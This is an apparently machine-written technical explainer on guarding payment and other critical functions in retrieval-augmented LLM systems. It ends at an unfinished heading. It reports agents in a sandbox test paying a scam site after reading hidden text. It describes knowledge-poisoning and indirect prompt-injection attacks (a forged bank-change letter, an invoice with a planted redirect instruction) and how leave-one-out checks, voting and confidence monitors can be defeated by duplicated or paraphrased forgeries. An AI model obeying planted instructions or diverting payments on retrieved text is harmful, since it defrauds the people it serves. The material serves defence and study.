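# Output monitoring and guardrails around critical functions in LLM applications that use external knowledge

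## How retrieved text reaches a critical function

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a large language model along with the query. The model can then use material that was not in its training data, such as last week's invoices or a hospital's current drug protocols. Besides answering questions, many RAG applications release payments, draft prescriptions or change machine settings, and the retrieved text helps determine what they do.

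Anyone who can put text where the system will fetch it can therefore influence the result without touching the model or the user's query. Developers add two kinds of components around the model to limit the damage. An output monitor scores or logs outputs and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. A guardrail can block, change or escalate an input, output or action before it takes effect.

### One request, from source to payment

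*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of retrieved text into six stages: external sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation and response. An application that can act adds a seventh stage, the action itself. For example, an accounts-payable assistant reads supplier documents for a company's finance staff and can call a payment function. This function is ordinary software that takes a supplier's name, an account number and an amount, and sends the money.

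The sources are invoices, contracts and letters, most of which arrive by email from outside the company. At the indexing stage the system cuts each document into passages and runs each passage through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clerk then types a request to pay the September invoice from Northgate Timber, an invented supplier. The retriever embeds the request too and computes, for every passage *T* and the query *Q*, a score

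S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for queries and for passages, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. It keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. The score measures relevance and nothing else. A forged letter about Northgate's bank account is highly relevant to a request to pay Northgate.

Next the system combines the chosen passages with the developer's instructions and the clerk's request to form the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces an output. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of these applications to this step, because instructions and outside data share one stream of ordinary language and no reliable mechanism keeps them apart. The model uses the context to generate either a message to the clerk or a structured call to the payment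 function, with the account number filled in. Unless something blocks the call, the payment software executes it.

### Where a check can sit

A developer can attach a check at several points along this path, and each point exposes different evidence.

| Position | What a check can see there | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Between retrieval and generation | The query and each retrieved passage | Any output, since the model has not run yet |
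| During generation | Internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each word | The finished answer |
| On the finished output | The answer, and the retrieved passages if the developer passes them on | Facts from outside the context, unless the developer supplies them |
| On the proposed action | The function and its arguments: supplier, account, amount | The reason for the choice, unless the system logs it |
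| After the action, across many requests | Patterns, such as several suppliers changing banks in one week | The chance to stop the first bad payment |

Researchers disagree about which position matters most. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) put a filter between the retriever and the generator. They object that output-side methods act too late, because planted passages may already have crowded the genuine ones out of the context. They are right about the cause, but a check on the output or the action can consult records that never passed through the retriever. It can also take into account how the system is using the text, whereas a passage filter must judge a letter before the system has settled whether to use it in a harmless summary or a money transfer.

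Most proposed defences leave planted text in the collection and try to limit what it does afterwards. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers in which the attacker starts by planting material before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defence papers that work mainly at that stage.

Whether a component is a monitor or a guardrail depends on how the developer connects it to the critical function. Suppose a component gives every proposed payment an abnormality score between 0 and 1. It is a monitor if it logs a score of 0.93 and emails the treasurer while the payment goes through. It is part of a guardrail if the payment function waits for a person whenever the score exceeds 0.9. Both have a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags. A guardrail's false positives delay payments to real suppliers, while a monitor's produce alarms that staff learn to ignore.

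### What makes a function critical

A critical function is an output or action whose failure causes serious or irreversible harm. One can judge whether a function is critical by how bad its failure would be, how fully the failure could be undone, and how soon someone would notice it.

Payment fraud has long caused large losses. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a business mailbox, typically to divert payments. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from this fraud for 2025, more than from any other type except investment fraud.

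Reversibility is a matter of degree. According to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site that summarised the FBI's annual report, the centre's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million (58%) of it. The rate for all diverted payments is probably lower, because these figures cover only the incidents that reached the team.

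How much money a victim can recover often depends on how soon someone notices the fraud. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a blog post from a company that sells payment-fraud protection, describes a hypothetical case in which the first warning comes when the real supplier asks where its money is. With ordinary payment terms, that could take weeks. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), a guide from a professional body for accountants, describes a real case in which an Australian construction firm paid an invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recouped most of the money.

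Errors in other functions vary in how much harm they do and how easily they can be reversed. A wrong drug dose can do permanent harm within the hour. An operator can often correct a wrong control setting by re-entering the old value, if nothing broke in the meantime. A poor summary of meeting notes does little harm and the reader may spot it at once, so a monitor may be enough. For a large transfer to a new account, a guardrail that acts before the payment is much more useful than an alarm that arrives after it.

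### Document A and Document B

The company in the example also keeps a vendor master file, its own list of approved suppliers and their bank details. Accountants interviewed for Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* urge companies to keep that list small and tidy, and to confirm a supplier is real before adding it. But without guardrails, the payment function accepts any account number the assistant passes to it. Two documents have reached the supplier mailbox.

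**Document A** is a letter in the name of Northgate, a real supplier of the company. It falsely states that Northgate has a new bank account and gives the number of an account held by a criminal. The letter contains no instructions to the model. It is a false-fact document, meaning that it misleads by stating something untrue.

**Document B** is an invoice with the correct goods and amount. Its notes field contains an instruction for the assistant to send the payment to a different account, which no one at the company asked for. Security researchers also call this kind of embedded instruction an indirect prompt injection.

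Both documents give the model manipulated context, meaning context that contains text someone planted or altered to change what the model says or does. Both can lead to the same call to the payment function with the same wrong account number. With A, the assistant does exactly what the clerk asked, so even a perfectly obedient model would pay the criminal. With B, the assistant follows someone else's request instead of the clerk's, which a model that treated retrieved text purely as information would not do. Munir and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that the planted text in the attacks they study will "encode a false fact, not an instruction".

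### How well false facts work

The standard demonstration of an attack with false-fact documents is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions in a collection of about 2.7 million clean texts, the knowledge source for Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google. The attacker knew each question in advance and could add text to the collection, but could not read the collection or query the model. The system retrieved five passages per question. The attack success rate, here the share of questions for which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, was 97% on Natural Questions and 99% and 91% on two other benchmarks, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

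For such an attack to work, the retriever has to include the planted passage among the *k* it selects, and the passage has to lead the model to the wrong answer. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model had almost no genuine evidence. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages and more clean text entered the context. Its success rate was also lower, at 72%, against an agent that could search in several steps before answering.

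Diluting planted text by retrieving more passages helps less than these results might suggest. Munir and colleagues ran attacks of the same design against a system that retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them planted. Without a defence, the attacks still succeeded in 67% of cases on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. Munir and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as their main generator, and the 2024 experiments relied on systems of the same generation, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would weigh five false passages against forty-five true ones.

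Zou and colleagues also planted text containing instructions for the same questions, which allows a rare direct comparison with planted false facts. The instructions succeeded in 62% of cases on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO, a lower rate than the false facts on each dataset. Much of the gap seems to come from retrieval. On HotpotQA, where the retriever picked up nearly all the planted text of either kind, the success rates differed by only six points.

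The attacker's two requirements are easier to meet with the payment assistant than with an encyclopedia. A request to pay Northgate's invoice is predictable, and adding a document to the collection takes one email. But the benchmark questions have short factual answers with no money attached, and a real mailbox may hold years of genuine Northgate invoices that show the old account number. The 97% therefore shows that the attack can work, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often it would succeed in accounts payable.

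### Planted instructions on the public web

Embedded instructions have been found outside the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million. About 81% came from the sites' own operators. Instances found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387, of which 87% were invisible to human visitors.

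The largest group of instances in this text is meant to make automated readers produce garbage. Other large groups forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material or are meant to expose bots. About 1,500 instances promote a product or a source, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

Google reached a similar view in an April 2026 post about its own scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a few crude attempts at data theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages behind that rise, so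 it could reflect a handful of new sites. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint reported real-world cases in the same week.

Both scans searched for wording aimed at machines, so neither could have found a page like Document A, which contains no such wording. Their counts therefore put no bound on the number of false-fact documents in circulation.

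A model that reads a planted instruction does not necessarily follow it. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the planted texts to 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and asked for a summary of the page. When the page was plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%. When the page kept its markup, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, partly because markup shows that a passage is hidden and partly because long pages exceeded some models' limits and produced errors. A RAG system that strips documents to plain text before indexing them therefore recreates the condition in which models followed planted instructions most often. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

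Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by a security vendor, comes closer to Document B because it involves payments rather than summaries. Its researchers found a live scam site posing as documentation for programming software, with hidden text that presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. They built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and exposed it to the site in a sandbox with no real funds. Of the 26 models they tried in the agent, 4 paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received real payments, but these were for larger amounts and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks, so they do not establish that this site ever caught a victim.

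Zscaler tested a second site, which imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and contained hidden text describing the site as the authoritative address. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine, one when the context contained only the fake site and the other when it also contained unrelated sources. No model accepted the fake when the context also included the official site.

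## Checking an answer against its sources

A model can have the right invoice in its context and still get the amount wrong, or add a discount that no document mentions. A grounding check, also called a faithfulness or groundedness check, compares the claims in the finished answer with the retrieved documents to find such errors.

### From an answer to a score

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, publish a complete set of instructions for such a check. They generated artificial company email archives to test question-answering systems, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. The grader splits an answer into individual claims and searches the retrieved passages for evidence on each one. It labels a claim supported if the passages directly back it, partly supported if they contain related evidence that does not fully confirm it, and unsupported if they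 contain no support. The score is

score = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / total claims.

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts-payable assistant to summarise the September invoice from Northgate Timber, and the assistant replies with four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the retrieved passages | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is for £18,400 | An invoice total of £18,400 | Supported | 1 |
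| It covers 40 pallets of softwood | The same goods and quantity | Supported | 1 |
| Payment is due on 14 October | Terms of 30 days from delivery, but no delivery date | Partly supported | 0.5 |
| Northgate gives 2% off for early payment | Nothing about discounts | Unsupported | 0 |

The score is (2 + 0.5 × 1) / 4 = 0.625, which the developer's software compares with a threshold. *RAG guardrails*, from the documentation for Dataiku's commercial platform for building AI applications, describes a minimum score for faithfulness to the retrieved text and another for relevance to the question. When an answer scores below the threshold, the platform rejects the request or substitutes an explanatory message. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, it would withhold the Northgate summary. If the assistant had left out the discount, the score would be 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 and the summary would pass, although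 nothing in the passages confirms the due date.

An average can also hide one dangerous error in a long answer. If the assistant makes ten claims about the invoice and invents only the bank account number, the answer scores 0.9. A developer who puts this check in front of a payment function should therefore require the sources to support both the account number and the amount, whatever the average.

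The scoring rule has two other weaknesses for this purpose. It gives the same zero to a claim that contradicts a passage and a claim that no passage mentions, although a contradiction is usually more alarming. The instructions tell the grader to mark common knowledge as supported, so a false claim can pass without evidence if the grader mistakes it for common knowledge.

### Classifiers and judges

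The labelling step needs its own model. One option is an entailment classifier, which is trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The developer supplies a passage as the first text and a claim as the second. These classifiers are usually small and need little compute, and they produce a probability that the developer can set a threshold on. They are less suited to claims that rest on several documents, such as a price that follows from an invoice and a contract together.

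The other option is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model given written instructions like those of Sutradhar and colleagues. A judge can combine passages and give a reason for each label. It costs more per answer, and its labels can change with the wording of the instructions. It also has the retrieved text in its context, which exposes it to any instructions planted there.

Neither type is accurate enough to trust without testing. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and tests how well several models keep to their sources. Each model answered 2,989 questions with the correct guideline passages already in its context. Lynx-70B, a language model built to detect unsupported answers, passed or failed each answer, and GPT-5 reviewed every failure. Lynx's precision, the share of its fail verdicts that were correct, was between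 0.36 and 0.57 depending on the model and prompt. For the small model Gemma 4 E4B with a basic prompt, GPT-5 confirmed 79 failures and attributed another 27 to refusals and 63 to omissions, which may make an answer unhelpful but not unfaithful to its sources.

A guardrail with that precision would block about as many faithful answers as unfaithful ones. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b was no better as a judge. It failed the validation tests Ren had set in advance, because it too labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. All these figures are measured against GPT-5's review, which no human reviewer confirmed.

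GPT-5 was also biased. To estimate how many failures Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 review 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, then scaled up the result. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B with the most detailed prompt, the estimated failure rate rose from 0.97% to 96%. Ren attributes this mainly to the length of Qwen's answers, which were the longest. GPT-5 counted medically sound elaboration as unsupported whenever it was missing from the three passages in the context.

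If one flagged claim is enough to fail an answer, longer answers are more likely to be failed by mistake. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, will fail about 10% of fully supported answers with five claims and 45% of those with thirty. Averaging the scores of all the claims creates the opposite problem, because a single error has little effect on the average in a long answer. Developers can avoid both problems by checking only the few claims that the critical function will act on.

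A single accuracy figure is also a poor basis for choosing between a classifier and a judge. Ren compared five language-model judges with physicians on a related task, deciding whether medical answers met each of a list of criteria. Where the physicians agreed with one another, gpt-oss-120b matched them in 81.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 71.8%. A rule that always answers "met" would have matched them in 85.2%, because most criteria were met. But when physicians judged a criterion not met, GPT-5 matched them in 81.9% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 67.9%, and the rule in none. Most claims in a working RAG system are probably supported too, so a checker that approves everything would score high on accuracy. Separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims, measured on the application's own documents, are a better basis for the choice.

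### What the check catches

Grounding checks work best at catching invented claims and claims that contradict the sources. Even when given the correct passages, Gemma 3n, another small model in Ren's test, contradicted them in 91 of its 2,989 answers and made unsupported additions in 96. When Ren tested the complete assistant with Gemma 3n, one answer recommended 250,000 units of a penicillin for syphilis, where the correct dose is 2.4 million. Another language model identified that error, and Ren notes that clinicians have yet to review such findings. If the right guideline is in the context, a grounding check can catch a wrong dose before a nurse acts on it. An invented bank account number is easier to catch, because a text search will show that it appears in none of the documents.

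A true statement that the model applies to the wrong question is harder to catch. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds a page about the film initially announced as the winner and gives that film as its answer. The page is accurate, so a filter that removes false documents would keep it.

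To measure this failure, the researchers rewrote benchmark questions to have different correct answers, and added true documents about the rewritten questions to the search results. They then tested three models on 100 of the original questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Tongyi Deep Research on the XBench benchmark, from 69.3% to 52.0%, and the model gave the rewritten question's answer in 27% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 3.3 points on the same benchmark. It opened at least one of the added documents in 2 of the 100 runs examined, compared with 74 for Tongyi. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it had used the fact about the rewritten question as a clue.

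Zhang and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the conditions of the original question fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports. This reduced the share of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the extra documents present rose only slightly, from 52.0% to 53.7%. They suggest separately checking that the evidence concerns the original question, but did not test this.

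Whether a grounding check catches an unsupported answer depends on how it splits the answer into claims. Suppose a genuine letter from Northgate gives an account for the return of pallet deposits, and the assistant proposes to pay the September invoice into it. The letter supports the claim "Northgate has an account ending in 3350" but not the claim "Northgate takes invoice payments in the account ending in 3350". If the check leaves out the purpose of the payment when it writes out the claim, it will miss the mistake.

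### Why Document A gets a full score

Suppose the retriever now returns Document A, the forged letter about Northgate's new bank account. The assistant tells the clerk that Northgate has changed banks, that the new account ends in 9082, that the September invoice is for £18,400, and that the payment should go to the new account. The letter or the invoice supports each of the four claims, so the score is 4 / 4 = 1.00.

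The check has worked as designed, because it tests whether the source supports the answer, not whether the source is genuine. Adding older invoices that show the genuine account, ending in 4417, may not change the result, since the grader looks for supporting evidence and the letter still provides it. The check can also penalise the right answer. If the retriever missed the old invoices and the assistant gave the genuine account anyway, no passage would support the number. A warning that the letter might be forged would lose points for the same reason.

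An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be wrong, even without an attacker. On one of the email archives that Sutradhar and colleagues built, a searching agent scored 0.928 for faithfulness but 0.777 for soundness, which measures how free an answer's claims are of errors when compared with a reference answer. In company email, a message from July may fully support a claim about a plan that the team abandoned in August.

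An attack can cause more wrong answers while the grounding measure seems to improve. For *In RAG We Trust*, Fasolino (2026) ran a small RAG system on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retrieved three passages per question, and altered some of them to assert falsehoods. Among the cases the model got right with clean passages, it got 35.7% wrong with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. In an earlier version of the experiment, Fasolino also counted an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages. By that measure, unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2% as the attack grew stronger.

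Fasolino later withdrew that finding. The measure compared each answer with the altered passages, so a copied falsehood looked well supported. It also counted every refusal as supported, and the model refused more often as more of its context became false. The study covers one model and 37 distinct questions, so the percentages are rough. But comparing answers with altered passages would be a flaw at any sample size, and a more careful claim-by-claim check would have the same flaw if it used those passages as evidence.

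A grounding check is slightly more useful against document B, the invoice with a planted instruction, than against document A. An embedded instruction often leads to output unrelated to the question, such as an advertisement in an invoice summary, which a relevance threshold may catch. In the payment example, however, the criminal's account number appears in the notes field of a retrieved invoice. The invoice supports a loosely worded claim that it gives this account for payment. At best, it partly supports the stricter claim that Northgate itself uses the account, because the note is only an instruction to the assistant about where to send the money. The check can therefore stop some payments caused by B.

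### Why refusing scores well

A system can also earn a high grounding score by saying very little. In *ORBITAI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 100 questions about an invented company's documents, tasks and chat messages without giving it access to any of them. The model declined to answer all twenty questions that had no answer in the company's records. It scored 1.00 for faithfulness, which the researchers measured only on those twenty questions for this setup. Its average correctness was about 6% on questions that needed one source and zero on those that needed several.

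The formula of Sutradhar and colleagues has no defined value for a plain refusal, because an answer with no claims gives 0 / 0. In practice a developer has to choose, and a full score is a natural choice since nothing in the answer is unsupported. Their overall score is a weighted sum:

0.30 × completeness + 0.30 × soundness + 0.15 × relevance + 0.15 × faithfulness + 0.10 × readability.

Their instructions don't count "I don't know" as unsound, and they count it as trivially relevant. If the grader also gave it full marks for faithfulness and readability, and zero for completeness, a system that refused every question would score 0.70. One of the two real systems they tested scored lower than that on two of the four archives (0.686 and 0.694). Someone who saw only the total might therefore prefer the system that never answers, although the completeness score would reveal the problem.

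Whether a refusal counts as good behaviour depends on the test. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, accepts an admission of missing information in its hallucination tests but rejects it in its tests for excessive refusal.

Developers often try to raise grounding scores by telling the model not to make things up. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions. The study inserted invented facts into long texts by Balzac and questioned four models about them, with and without an instruction to indicate when the text lacks the answer. With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. When the text filled its whole context window, the instruction lowered that share from 89% to 72%.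 The other three models found nearly as many facts with the instruction as without it, and one of them, DeepSeek-v3.2-chat, also became more faithful. The loss in facts found therefore depends on the model, and a developer can measure it by tracking how many answerable questions the system answers.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model rejected the false text either. In Fasolino's experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered value also declined to commit to an answer. If software extracts an account number from such a reply and ignores the refusal, the money could still go to the criminal.

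### Removing one passage at a time

A check that treats all retrieved text as one body of evidence cannot distinguish a false document from a true one, but disagreements between documents can provide a clue. Such disagreements also occur without attackers. Ren traced 16 of the apparent failures in the medical test to contradictions within the guideline collection.

A leave-one-out test looks for passages that the answer depends on. The system answers the question with all the passages in the context, then answers it again with each passage removed in turn. *RAGuard* (2026) uses this method to find planted passages without labelled examples of attacks. It measures signals such as how similar each new answer is to the original and how much the model's uncertainty changes. An experimental version also records whether removing a passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, but a live system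 cannot use that signal because it would need to know the right answer already.

Suppose the context contains the forged letter and four old Northgate invoices that list the account ending in 4417. The assistant proposes the account ending in 9082 because the letter announces a change. Removing any one invoice doesn't affect the answer, but removing the letter changes it to 4417, so the test flags the letter.

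A genuine letter about a new account would produce the same pattern. The test shows that the payment depends on a single document, which is a good reason to confirm the change with Northgate but not evidence of fraud. The test requires 6 runs of the model for 5 passages, or 51 for 50.

An attacker can defeat the simple version of the test by sending the forged letter twice. When the system removes one copy, the other still leads the assistant to the criminal's account, so the answer doesn't change and neither copy looks influential. Removing passages in pairs would expose the two letters, but the system would have to test 10 pairs for five passages and 1,225 for fifty, and an attacker could defeat this version too by sending a third copy.

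### A vote among passages

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG, a defence that prevents one passage from influencing how the model uses another. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer the question from each group alone. It then combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one can contribute. Repeatedly sampling an answer from the full context would not achieve this, because every run would include the forged letter.

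Combining the answers is difficult because correct answers can differ in wording. One of RobustRAG's methods extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without the passages in its context. At each step of writing, the other method combines the probabilities that the separate runs assign to every possible next word. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a single corrupted run has a limited effect on the total.

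For the account number, the method is close to a simple vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages about Northgate's account and asks the model each question with one passage at a time. If one passage is forged, the genuine account ending in 4417 wins four votes to one, but if three are forged, the criminal's account ending in 9082 wins three to two.

More generally, suppose *n* of the retrieved passages originally support the right answer, and the attacker adds *k′* false ones. In the worst case, each false passage pushes a useful one out of the results. This leaves *n* − *k′* votes for the truth and *k′* against it, so the truth is sure to win a simple majority only if

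n > 2k′.

If all five retrieved passages offer an answer, the correct answer can withstand two false passages but not three. Passages without useful information do not help. If three of the five are delivery notes with no account number, one genuine invoice and one forged letter produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues therefore state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

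Limiting the attacker's influence lets researchers prove that some answers are safe against any text the attacker might write, even with full knowledge of the defence. Let *M*(*r*, *a*) be 1 if the response *r* is correct, judged against the correct answer *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. A question is certified if *M*(*r′*, *a*) = 1 for every response *r′* that the attacker could cause with up to *k′* malicious passages. The certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the researchers can prove this.

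On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary RAG system answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. An attack might succeed, but would not necessarily, on the 33% of questions that RobustRAG answered correctly without certification. Against actual attacks with false facts and embedded instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

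These experiments mostly let the attacker control a small share of the passages, such as one in ten. The researchers consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results. It is less realistic for a supplier mailbox, because anyone can send it ten letters. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. The limit on each passage's influence would carry over to a newer model, but the percentages would have to be measured again.

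Voting protects against Document B as well as Document A. A planted instruction can take over the run that includes it but not the others, so it controls only one vote. This protection depends on keeping the payment function out of the separate runs. If each run could call that function, B could trigger a payment before the system counted the votes.

Voting does not work for some questions. If only one document gives the amount of the September invoice, no majority can exist. A question that requires both an invoice and a contract cannot be answered if the two never appear in the same run. Putting more passages in each run reduces this problem but lets each false passage affect a larger share of the answers. If six passages are split into three pairs, one false passage corrupts a third of the answers, rather than a sixth if each passage is used alone.

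Recent changes are a more serious problem for payments. If Northgate really does change banks, one genuine letter will give the new account while years of invoices give the old one, so the old account will win the vote. Xiang and colleagues refuse to give newer documents more weight because an attacker can manipulate dates. A company can accept this result if the software treats the minority answer as a reason to hold the payment and contact the supplier.

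### When the votes are copies

A vote helps only to the extent that the passages provide separate evidence. Suppose each of five passages has a 10% chance of containing the wrong account number. If the errors are independent, three or more passages will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If all five copy the same letter, they will all be wrong 10% of the time, so the vote is no more reliable than a single passage.

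Ordinary office work produces such copies. An employee forwards Document A to a colleague, who quotes it in a reply and saves it to a shared folder. The mailbox and the folder now hold the same false account number in four places, although the criminal sent only one email. An attacker can also repeat a false claim on purpose. In the PoisonedRAG experiments by Zou and colleagues, planted passages filled nearly all five slots in the context, so a vote among those passages would have confirmed the false answer.

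Retrieving more passages helps only if many of the extra ones contain the right answer. In the experiments by Munir and colleagues, at most five of fifty passages were planted, so a vote could succeed if more than five of the other passages contained the right answer. For an obscure question, only two might contain it.

Drawing random subsets does not remove the problem. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight passages, draws several subsets of three, and combines numerical representations of their content. In its standard experiment, the attacker controls 20% of the passages, rounded down to one. A random subset avoids that false passage 62.5% of the time. With two copies of it, only 36% of subsets would avoid both.

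Software can remove exact duplicates before the vote, but an attacker can use a language model to write the same lie in five different ways. More broadly, Xu and colleagues find in their survey that many defences rely on planted text looking unusual, while recent attacks produce fluent passages that fit the rest of the collection.

Counting origins is more promising than counting passages. A forwarded email and the original would share one vote, as would all letters from the same sender. This works well for accidental copies if the system records where each passage came from. It is weaker against an attacker who sends letters from five addresses or has broken into Northgate's real mailbox. For a payment, one comparison with the company's own vendor master file would be better evidence than any number of votes among incoming letters, as long as the attacker cannot change that file.

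## Warning signs in the model's confidence and attention

Grounding checks and votes compare pieces of text. Software that runs the model itself can also record signals such as the probability the model assigned to each word and which documents it drew on. Detectors built on these signals don't need a trusted record to compare the answer against. This makes them appealing as a defense against Document A, the forged letter about Northgate's bank account, because an answer copied from that letter gets a perfect score on a grounding check.

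### Four signals and the access they need

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. It also computes attention weights, which determine how much each token in the context contributes to the next step. Researchers have looked for traces of planted documents in four signals from this process.

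| Signal | What the software records | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | The average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote | Token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return |
| Agreement across samples | How similar the answers are when the model answers the same question several times | Only the ability to ask again |
| Attention per document | How much weight the model places on each document while it writes | The model's internals |
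| Activations | The numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to an answer | The model's internals |

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many current models are proprietary and expose only their inputs and outputs. A company that rents such a model can ask the same question repeatedly and sometimes get token probabilities, but it usually cannot read attention or activations. To monitor those, it has to run an open model itself or rely on the provider.

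### Why low confidence is the wrong alarm

Many hallucination detectors assume that a model is less confident when it makes something up. This can work when the documents do not fit the question. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), pairing passages with questions meant for other passages raised the average entropy of Llama 2's output, a measure of its uncertainty, from 0.39 to 0.90. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones made most systems less certain and less accurate on two of three test sets.

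A planted false fact can have the opposite effect. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require facts from more than one document. The clean context held five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For the poisoned context, the researchers replaced two of the five with false passages made by the PoisonedRAG method of Zou and colleagues. The model answered each question ten times. For an answer of *T* tokens, its confidence was

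P_mean = (1/T) Σ P(y_t | y_<t, X),

where *y_t* is the token at position *t*, *y_<t* stands for the tokens before it, and *X* is the context. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.8.

Poisoned answers had higher average confidence than clean ones, and their confidence varied less. The ten answers to a question also resembled one another more closely when the context was poisoned. An alarm for low confidence or disagreement would therefore tend to flag clean answers instead of poisoned ones. This is plausible because Document A states the new account number plainly, which makes a confident answer likely, whereas several genuine but incomplete documents might lower the model's confidence. Flagging high confidence or close agreement instead would not help much, because a clear and genuine invoice also produces a confident answer.

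*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) also reports that misleading context can lead models to give wrong answers with high certainty. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) describes detailed, confident wrong answers that closely follow false passages, although it covers only two models and a small set of questions.

Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure can also fail when a retrieved passage supports a false answer, because the passage appears to contain enough information. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages held an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a false answer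 and the other four held none, they answered 41.6% (13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets). Of those responses, 63% repeated the false answer and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference.

Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave without documents, and rejected the answer if the two conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. Unlike attention, this comparison works through an ordinary commercial interface. It is of little use for a payment, because a model without documents has no information about where Northgate banks. Setiawan's rule keeps the document-based answer whenever the model abstains or reports low confidence without documents, so the criminal's account number would go through.

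### Measuring where the attention goes

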